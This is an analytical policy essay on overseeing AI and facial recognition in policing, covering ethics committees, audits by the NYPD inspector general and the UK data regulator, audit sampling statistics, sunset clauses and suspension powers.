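West Midlands Police in England and the region's elected police and crime commissioner set up an ethics committee in 2019. Its volunteer members included lawyers, data specialists and people with experience of community work. They reviewed projects from the force's data lab and published their advice. They could ask for more information or recommend that a project go ahead, change or stop.

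The committee raised concerns about an early model for predicting which known offenders would commit more harmful crimes, and asked for more detail about how officers would use the scores. It also rejected the flawed "most serious violence" model in its existing form.

The chief constable still made the final decisions. The committee couldn't set rules for the other 42 forces or punish officers who ignored its advice. Marion Oswald, the law professor who chaired it, has argued that such a committee needs to work within clear law and scientific standards and can't replace them. Her research with colleagues also suggests that a tool is hard to track once officers start using it, so a panel can give good advice on a proposal and never learn that police later used the tool for something else.

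In a 2026 workshop, Jorgensen and colleagues tested a way to involve people before a force has spent money on a tool. The 30 participants were 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and 4 academics. They worked in six mixed groups, which the organizers reshuffled at midday. For each of 13 uses of AI, the groups received a short description with an example, the goals and the known risks. They rated the use green, amber or red and wrote down their conditions. The researchers analyzed 76 completed worksheets.

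Only profiling, victim prediction, and software that advises police whether to continue an investigation had average ratings worse than amber. The organizers had asked about racial bias, but the groups also discussed whether each tool would work and who would benefit. Live facial recognition got amber from all three groups that rated it. Their conditions included using it only against "high-harm crime" and not for minor offenses such as cannabis use.

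Some community representatives hesitated to speak at first because they lacked technical knowledge. Many of the police officers knew no more about AI but needed less encouragement. A city that limits its panel to people who feel qualified may therefore hear mostly from the police.

The ratings don't transfer well. Most British officers don't carry guns, so a mistaken match is less likely to end in a shooting than in the United States. Jorgensen and colleagues note that people who refuse to work with the police were absent, and warn that citing the study as community support for a technology would misuse it. They also disclose that one of them had paid work as a police contractor. The workshop is better evidence that such a group can produce useful conditions than that those conditions are right.

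### National expertise and vendors

Britain is trying to centralize technical expertise. In April 2026 the Home Office announced £115 million for a center called Police.AI, which is supposed to help all 43 forces in England and Wales adopt AI in a "rapid and responsible" way. The National Police Chiefs' Council expects AI to save six million hours of work a year, equivalent to 3,000 officers.

A national center could test a product once, using experts a small force could never afford, instead of leaving 43 forces to test it separately. But a flaw the center missed could spread to every force. A center whose job is rapid adoption also has a reason to approve products. Daragh Murray, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, told the New Statesman that the center's safeguards amount to self-regulation without a proper legal framework. The center's structure and leadership were still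 unclear in May 2026. It could reasonably test error rates and recommend match thresholds, but Parliament should decide which crimes justify using the tools.

Vendors have even less claim to decide. Axon, the company that makes Tasers, had an ethics board of outside experts, including Friedman. In 2022 the company asked the board about a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would have used only where a drone might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against it.

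A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days after the shooting, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings, including in schools. Board members had urged the company not to announce the project. Smith said he wanted to start a public conversation. He paused the project within days, but nine of the twelve board members, including Friedman, resigned anyway.

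The drone would still have fired a Taser, but the scope of its mission had changed. It would now operate in schools, around children, and with live video from school cameras. No legislature or school board had asked for any of this. Smith may have sincerely wanted to save lives, and after Uvalde many parents would have welcomed almost any idea that might work. Those are reasons to let companies propose missions, but they don't justify letting companies choose them, especially just after a massacre.

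The board's resignation drew public attention, but it also removed the critics from the company. In 2019, Axon had followed the board's advice not to put facial recognition on its body cameras. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that checked faces against a watchlist of about 7,000 people. A company can reverse a voluntary limit at any time, so a city that depends on such a limit should write it into the contract and into its own law.

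### A sample mandate

This sample is for an American city that wants a system that targets only violent crime. The numbers are invented, and a real city would have to adapt the terms to its state's law.

| | The rule | Who sets it | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Fewer deaths and serious injuries from violence, measured with anonymous hospital data | City council | The health department publishes the figures |
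| Offenses | Homicide, rape, robbery, aggravated assault and kidnapping, if someone inflicts or threatens serious injury; stalking without that condition | State legislature | An officer classifies the incident and a supervisor from another unit confirms it |
| People | Live searches only for kidnap victims and people wanted on a warrant for a listed offense; at most 50 names at a time | State legislature decides who qualifies; council sets the maximum | A judge approves each name |
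| Data | City video, emergency calls and anonymous injury locations; no alerts from private networks; immediate deletion of faces that don't match | Council, under a state ban on using the data for other offenses | Software blocks other sources and deletes the faces |
| Permitted actions | Send a patrol, alert an officer or search for an approved name; no automated force or detention | Council, after public advice from a citizen panel | An officer decides what to do about each alert |
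| Place and time | Two named districts, on Friday and Saturday nights, for one year | Council | The police chief chooses the streets and hours within those limits |

The state sets the offenses because neighboring departments need the same limit. Its ban on other uses should expressly override general powers to demand evidence, as the German toll law does. The council controls the parts that depend most on local conditions, and a judge decides on individual names because those decisions depend on evidence. The vendor sets nothing. The citizen panel has no veto, but the council must answer its advice in writing before it votes.

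Any of these bodies can apply a tighter limit than the mandate requires. Only the body that set a limit can loosen it, and only after notice, an impact report, a public hearing and a vote. An on-call judge can allow the few emergency actions that the council has approved in advance, but only to protect an identifiable person in immediate danger.

If stabbings move from one street to another in the same district, the chief can move patrols that evening. If they move to a third district, she has to ask the council. If the mayor wants to use the system against car theft, only the legislature can allow it, by changing the covered offenses for the whole state. That could take a year or more, and some car owners will reasonably complain. The delay gives people who supported a system against violence time to object before its purpose changes.

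Most American police departments have 25 officers or fewer, and many of their towns couldn't write an impact report or staff a citizen panel. The state could publish a template for the mandate, test the software and lend towns an adviser. The town council would then only have to choose the places, the hours and the maximum number of names, or decide it doesn't need the system.

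## Who should review and audit the system, and with what powers?

Once a council has authorized an automated policing system, somebody has to check that police use it only as the mandate allows, find out whether it reduces violence, and decide whether the mandate should continue. These are separate jobs, because police compliance and a fall in assaults can each occur without the other.

| Job | Who suits it | What they need |
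|---|---|---|
| Check that uses stayed within the mandate | An inspector general (an official who investigates a public agency from outside it) or a data protection regulator | Search logs, case files and the power to question officers |
| Measure the effect on violence | The health department, with outside researchers | Injury data, including from similar places without the system |
| Decide whether to continue | The elected body that granted the mandate | Results from the other two jobs, and a public hearing |

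An inspector might report that the system prevented 20 serious assaults and recorded 30,000 people by name. The inspector has no better claim than the voters to decide whether preventing those assaults justifies recording that many people, because that is a political question.

Police should not have all three jobs of choosing what to log, picking the measure of success and recommending whether they keep the tool. New York's police department (NYPD) has a poor record of checking itself. A court-appointed monitor reviews stops and searches by special units that the department created in 2022 to fight violent crime. ABC Color's *Unidades de Policía de Nueva York realizan detenciones inconstitucionales, según informe* (2026) reports that two legal groups pointed to the monitor's finding that the department had gone about three years without auditing stops. The groups added that when the department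 did audit them, it routinely approved stops and searches that the monitor later found unconstitutional. The groups are critics of the department, but they were citing a monitor who answers to a court.

Police still need to check their own work every day, because they know the cases and an outsider will review only a small share of them. San Francisco's police found other agencies' indirect license-plate searches by auditing their own logs. Self-audits are useful as long as someone else can repeat them.

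Often no one measures results. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* describes a November 2026 report on facial recognition searches of recorded images, by the inspectorate of police forces in England and Wales. Police make more than 300,000 such searches a year, but forces generally "couldn't clearly show performance improvements" from them. The inspectorate had earlier urged police to search more. That advice may have been right, but an inspectorate that promotes a tool is not the best judge of whether it works.

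### What New York's inspector general found

New York City's inspector general for the police works in the city's Department of Investigation. The POST Act, a 2020 city law, requires police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology and the inspector general to audit their compliance every year. In November 2026, the inspector general published a review of facial recognition. It found that the NYPD "largely" complied with the law but had broken some of its own policies and failed to meet some legal requirements, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*.

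The NYPD's Facial Identification Section ran about 26,000 facial recognition analyses in 2025. Department policy requires a second person to review possible matches and a supervisor to approve them before investigators receive them. Some units did not document the second person's review, so the inspectors had trouble telling whether it had happened.

The Intelligence Division ran its own searches and kept separate records. About 33% of the searches it recorded in 2024 and 2025 were marked as not reviewed by a supervisor. The inspectors thought the written rule was ambiguous, so not all of these were clear violations. The 33% figure also can't be applied to the 26,000 analyses, which came from a different unit.

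Officers also sent photographs to be searched against outside databases. Between October 2023 and October 2025, the department logged 98 approved requests for these searches, all from the Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau to Customs and Border Protection, the federal border agency. The approvals did not follow the policy then in force, and the records showed no refusals and little explanation of why requests were approved. The review didn't establish which databases the border agency searched, so New Yorkers cannot tell whether the agency compared the photographs with immigration records.

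An NYPD investigator had a fire department official look up a pro-Palestinian demonstrator in Clearview AI. A judge later found that the search "clearly contravene[d] official NYPD policy." The Legal Aid Society, which represents defendants who can't afford a lawyer, had asked for an investigation in August 2025, alleging that police were using other agencies to get around their own limits.

Inspectors found that the software included a paintbrush tool and let users export photographs to edit elsewhere, although NYPD policy did not permit such extensive editing. Officials admitted that some former investigators had heavily altered images before searching, but said that current staff do not. An altered face can match someone who looks like the edited picture but not much like the suspect. The department also had no routine for checking new federal accuracy tests after a vendor updated its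 algorithm. Inspectors also identified seven searches of juvenile arrest photographs over about three months.

The inspector general made 17 recommendations, including a formal procedure and auditable records for searches through other agencies, and consistent approval by supervisors. The NYPD said it had already moved the Intelligence Division's searches into one center and its requests into a central case system.

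The review shows how much an inspector can learn from records that police would not otherwise publish. But the report came about 15 months after the complaint, which is a long time if improper searches are continuing. Understaffing may be part of the reason. Streetsblog's *Mayor Mamdani Has Not Staffed Up NYPD Oversight Office* (2026) reported in May that the inspector general had 10 staff, down from 37 in 2017, and five open investigations rather than the usual two dozen or so. The head of the office had resigned in December, and the city had only recently begun looking for a replacement.

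### Audits that police agree to

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has taken a more cooperative approach. It can compel an audit by formal notice, but it audited police facial recognition with each force's consent. Between August 2025 and August 2026 it published the results of five audits. The first covered both South Wales and Gwent, and the others covered Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester. An audit of London's Metropolitan Police was due later in 2026.

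The ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025) describes how auditors reviewed selected policies and records, interviewed selected staff and watched demonstrations of the software. They assessed whether the use was necessary and proportionate, whether the design met expectations of fairness and accuracy, and whether the whole process complied with data protection law.

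Live facial recognition and searches of recorded images both received "high" assurance, the top rating. Essex got "high" for recorded images and "reasonable" for live use. Leicestershire, which had not used live facial recognition, got "reasonable" for recorded images. The ICO tailored each audit to the force and warns against comparing the ratings.

The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* reports mixed results across the audits. Forces generally had a documented legal basis and were careful not to use more data than they needed for live deployments, but they handled recorded images less well. The areas needing urgent attention included senior oversight, staff training, records of where images came from and who received them, deletion, and checks for accuracy and bias. The ICO made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part.

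That is a better response than New York's inspector general has often received. A force that invited its auditors has less reason to fight them, and may show them problems it would hide from an investigator. But "accepted in part" can mean that the force accepted only a little of a recommendation, and a force that has accepted a recommendation hasn't necessarily carried it out.

Consent also limits what an audit can prove. A force with something to hide could decline, or press for a scope that leaves out its worst practice, unless the regulator is prepared to use its compulsory power. The South Wales and Gwent report covers only the agreed areas and warns that its ratings may not be a comprehensive assessment of compliance. The auditors made 17 recommendations to the two forces, two of them high priority, but the public sees only a summary that describes five areas for improvement and doesn't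 identify the high-priority recommendations.

The National Physical Laboratory, which tests measurement technology for the British government, found in 2024 that the facial recognition algorithm on the national police database was biased, but this came to light only in December 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney complained that the regulator had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. An auditor's mandate should therefore require the police and the vendor to report known faults within a few days, even if nobody has asked about them.

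Essex Police shows that a force can act on such a fault by itself. It commissioned two studies of its live system, and one indicated a possible bias in how often the software recognized people on the watchlist. The force paused its deployments before the ICO's audit in November 2025. By March 2026 it had revised its procedures and was confident enough to restart, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The pause was responsible, but the force itself also decided when the problem was solved.

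None of these audits could test whether police used facial recognition only for violent crime, because no British law sets that limit and auditors can enforce a narrow mandate only if somebody has written one. A force that used the technology only to find shoplifters could still get a high rating for data protection.

### Which law does the auditor apply?

In the Netherlands, government algorithms are audited by the Court of Audit, the national spending watchdog, which chooses its own subjects. *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), published in May 2022, examined nine algorithms and judged the risks low for three and medium to high for six. The police's Crime Anticipation System, which predicted where and when the risk of incidents would be high, failed the audit, while an algorithm that helps assess whether people are medically fit to drive passed.

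The government disputed part of that verdict. The police had concluded that the law did not require a formal privacy assessment of the system, and the auditors marked them down under Europe's general data protection law. In an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the justice minister objected that a separate Dutch law governs police data and that nobody could predict how the system would have fared under that law.

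Whoever was right, the dispute gave the police a reason to discount the finding. A city can avoid this by naming the applicable laws in the mandate and letting the police challenge the audit criteria before the audit starts. Later objections to the criteria should not delay the results.

The system changed later. Justice minister Van Weel (2026) told parliament that until the end of 2022 it had used neighborhood statistics from the national statistics office alongside crimes reported by residents and businesses. He was answering questions about a report in the newspaper NRC that the police had quietly abandoned the system. Those questions came nearly four years after the audit, so there is little basis for crediting the audit with ending the system.

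Shutting a system down without a public explanation also wastes evidence. Other police forces should know whether it failed to predict crime, or worked but was unfair, before they buy something similar. A mandate should require a public final report when a system shuts down, covering what it did, what it cost and why it stopped.

### What can 299 clean searches prove?

No auditor can investigate 26,000 searches one by one, so auditors take a sample. Suppose they choose 299 at random, examine each case file and find no violations. If a share *p* of all searches broke the rules, the chance that *n* random searches are all clean is

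(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 299, the result is 0.99<sup>299</sup>, or just under 5%. If 1% or more of the searches were violations, the auditors would have had less than a 5% chance of finding none, so they can report with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1%.

Because 1% of 26,000 is 260, the clean sample is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 260 violations.

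| Random searches checked, all clean | Violation rate is below | Violations still possible among 26,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | About 1,300 |
| 299 | 1% | About 260 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | About 26 |

Cutting the limit by a factor of ten takes about ten times as much work. If the 299 searches had included one violation, the limit would rise to about 1.6%, or roughly 410 searches.

The calculation also assumes that auditors recognize every violation in their sample, but a personal search under a real case number looks fine in the log. If auditors catch only half of the violations in their sample, the true rate could be as high as 2%, which is 520 searches. To catch such searches, auditors need to read the case file and sometimes call the detective.

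Random samples are bad at finding rare abuses, including the worst ones. If five of the 26,000 searches were for stalking, a sample of 299 would have only about a 6% chance of including any of them. Auditors should also examine suspicious searches, such as those with no stated reason, those made by off-duty officers and repeated searches for the same person. They have to report those results separately, because if 10 out of 50 suspicious searches turn out to be improper, that doesn't mean 20% of all searches are.

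Auditors need to check every record in small but sensitive categories. Even if the NYPD's 98 requests to the border agency had been in the same log as the 26,000 analyses, a random sample of 299 would have included only about one of those requests. An auditor could read all 98 in a week or two.

The British rule for self-audits sets the wrong sample size. Each police force in England and Wales has to examine 1% of its searches of recorded images. A force with 25,000 searches checks 250 records, and if all are clean, its violation rate is probably below about 1.2%. A force with 900 searches checks only nine, and even if all are clean, its violation rate could plausibly be as high as 28%. Certainty depends mostly on the number of records checked and hardly at all on their share of the total, so a small force should check a much larger share.

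Most forces did not follow the audit rule. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports the inspectorate's national figures. Two forces had audited the correct number of records and ten had audited more than required. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors who could not access the national database, and 22 sent in incomplete returns or none.

### Searches that are missing from the log

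Auditors who sample a log can find only the searches recorded in it. The search that an NYPD investigator arranged through the fire department would not have appeared among the NYPD's 26,000 logged searches. Auditors could have checked all of those, found no problems, and still missed it.

In a larger example, at least two dozen New York police officers made 1,710 license plate searches in Flock Safety's national database between March 2023 and December 2025, although the NYPD never had a contract with the company. Infobae's *Agentes del NYPD utilizaron las cámaras Flock para rastrear vehículos* (2026) reports that Flock representatives had offered the officers a free trial. For nearly 1,000 of the searches, officers gave a vague reason, such as "investigation", or none. The department found no evidence that anyone had searched for purposes other than investigation, but it did not know who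 had first approved the access.

Two advocacy groups discovered the searches in public records from other places, which a website had collected. An official auditor should be able to investigate more thoroughly by obtaining access logs directly from vendors and other agencies. A city can require this in its contracts, but it has no contract with a company that offers free trials. The city therefore also has to forbid officers from accepting free trials, and ask likely suppliers every year whether any city employee has an account.

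Auditors can also check the log against case files from arrests. Suppose they find 200 case files that mention a facial recognition match, and 20 of those searches are missing from the log. The log then omits about 10% of the searches that end up in case files. This check would miss searches that police never mention in a file, such as one to identify a protester. Defense lawyers and whistleblowers may be the only people who can uncover those, so the inspector needs to accept complaints from both and protect the whistleblowers from retaliation.

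Sometimes a police department has evidence of a violation in its own computers but hasn't looked for it. In November 2024, an NYPD officer assigned to a federal task force on violent gangs violated city law by setting up automatic alerts for people wanted for possible civil immigration enforcement. amNewYork's *NYPD officer violated sanctuary city laws* cites a police source who said the NYPD didn't know about the alerts until the city's Department of Investigation asked. The investigators found no sign that the alerts had led to any further police action.

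### What happens after the audit?

Auditors can usually recommend changes but not order them. In 2023 the NYPD was still rejecting more than 93% of the inspector general's recommendations on complying with the POST Act, according to the campaign group S.T.O.P. The rejection rate for all of the inspector general's recommendations is lower, at about 17% (47 rejections), according to the office's twelfth annual report, published in 2026.

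A recommendation can have an effect even after it is rejected. In 2022 the NYPD turned down proposals to record how its staff altered photographs before running facial recognition searches. The city council made such records compulsory in a 2025 law, which also required annual audits of the technology. This worked because the proposals and the refusal were both public, so council members could see what the police had declined to do.

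Auditors should also keep checking after an agency accepts their recommendations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2021 that criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had used outside facial recognition services and had no way of tracking which ones. The IRS set up an approval process. In May 2024 it told the GAO that it had "no plans to use the technology in the future", so the GAO closed its recommendation to assess the risks. In March 2026 the IRS's criminal investigators bought a $63,000 subscription to Clearview AI, according to Biometric Update's *IRS buys Clearview access in facial recognition reversal*.

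The 2024 statement may have been honest, since plans change, but the GAO may have erred in treating a plan as permanent. A city auditor could close such a recommendation with a provision that it reopens automatically if the agency buys or tries the technology again.

At a minimum, an inspector needs access to the logs without asking the police to extract them, the power to compel documents and testimony, and the right to publish without police approval. Police should have to answer each recommendation in writing by a deadline. The inspector's budget also has to be hard to cut. One option is to reserve a fixed share of the city's spending on automated policing, such as 5%, so that the budget grows with the system.

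### Do renewal votes ever end a program?

A council can review a mandate in several ways, and they differ most in what happens if nobody does anything.

| | If nobody acts | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The authorization ends | Supporters have to win a vote | They can extend it in a hurry, just before the deadline |
| Annual renewal vote | Depends on the ordinance | Regular chance to change the limits | Little new evidence each year |
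| Public reporting | The system continues | Reporters and residents can find problems | Police usually write the reports |
| Power to suspend | The system continues | Works within hours | The person who holds it may be afraid to use it |

The record of renewals looks discouraging at first. After bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham pubs in November 1974, the British Parliament passed an emergency terrorism law with "Temporary Provisions" in its title. Parliament had to renew the law every six months at first and later every year, and it kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law took over in 2001. France extended its algorithmic video experiment despite a mixed evaluation, and Congress renewed Section 702, the foreign surveillance law, in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

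Legislators who vote to renew a power often fear the same blame as a police chief who sets a deletion deadline. They also tend to hear from the agency that uses the power, which can describe its successes in detail, while the people it watched may not know they were watched.

Some expiry dates have mattered, though. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the government demand business records, and Congress extended it several times after 2005. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was using Section 215 to collect the phone records of most Americans. In January 2014 a federal privacy board reported that it could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorized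 the program. Section 215 was due to expire within weeks, so supporters could not preserve the program by doing nothing, and in June Congress ended the bulk collection. It let the underlying power expire in 2020.

Section 702 has also lapsed, although collection continues under existing court orders. Austin let its plate-reader program lapse in 2025. San Diego's council renewed its program, then revoked it eleven months later after news of the internal investigations, so the vote to revoke did not depend on a sunset clause.

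These cases are too few to give a rate, and people remember the dramatic ones. But the phone records program and San Diego's plate readers were both renewed at least once before they ended, and each later vote followed new facts that the operator had not volunteered. A renewal deadline seems to do little if legislators have no more information than last time. It is much more useful when they receive an independent audit a month or two beforehand.

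The timing of each review should therefore depend on when the evidence will be available. An inspector can check a year of searches in time for an annual vote, but the effect on violence takes longer to measure. In a district with about 100 serious assaults a year, the total often varies by ten or so by chance, so a fall to 90 in the first year would be weak evidence that the system had reduced violence. A council that authorizes a system for one year should expect to base its first renewal mainly on compliance and false alarms. It could then set a firm expiry date after three or four years, when researchers should be able to detect a large effect if there is one.

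The ordinance should also make the authorization expire, and the software stop accepting searches, unless the council votes to renew. Each renewal should restate the full mandate, including all five dimensions of scope. Supporters will object that a budget quarrel could make the council miss the vote and shut off a useful system. That is a fair concern, so the council could allow one extension of perhaps 60 days, with no change to the limits.

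Public reports can have an effect between votes. The Detroit police department's reports to its civilian board show that facial recognition searches fell from 100 in 2023 to 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* attributes much of this decline to the 2024 settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit. The reports let residents see the decline, though they did not cause it by themselves. They also show that only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead.

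### Who can switch it off between votes?

The inspector should be able to suspend the system at once, for up to 30 days, without waiting for the council to vote. For example, an inspector might discover that an outside agency has been searching the city's cameras without leaving a record, two weeks before the council next meets. The council should have to decide what happens next before the suspension ends.

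Suspending a system that works allows crimes it would have prevented. In the invented city where facial recognition prevented 100 serious assaults a year, turning it off for 30 days would mean about eight more assaults. A missing signature on a form does not justify that harm. Suspension may be justified when nobody can tell who is using the system, because then nobody can tell how much harm it is doing either. The mandate should list the grounds for suspension in advance and let the inspector turn off only the part that failed, such as access by outside agencies.

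Inspectors may still hesitate to suspend the system, since they would share the blame for an assault during the suspension. Some suspensions could therefore be automatic, for instance when police miss the deadline for handing over logs. This would give police a strong reason to hand them over and spare inspectors a decision they could be blamed for.

The end of a suspension has to be as public as its start. The US Department of the Interior recommended a moratorium on facial recognition by its law enforcement branches, and as of May 2024 all of them had assured the department that they weren't using it. By January 2026 the Bureau of Indian Affairs was using Clearview AI. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* found no public record of when the moratorium had ended or which policy had replaced it. The bureau may have had good reasons,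 since its intended uses included cases of missing and murdered people. Before a suspended system restarts, a city should require a signed, published decision that states what went wrong, what has changed and who checked the repair.
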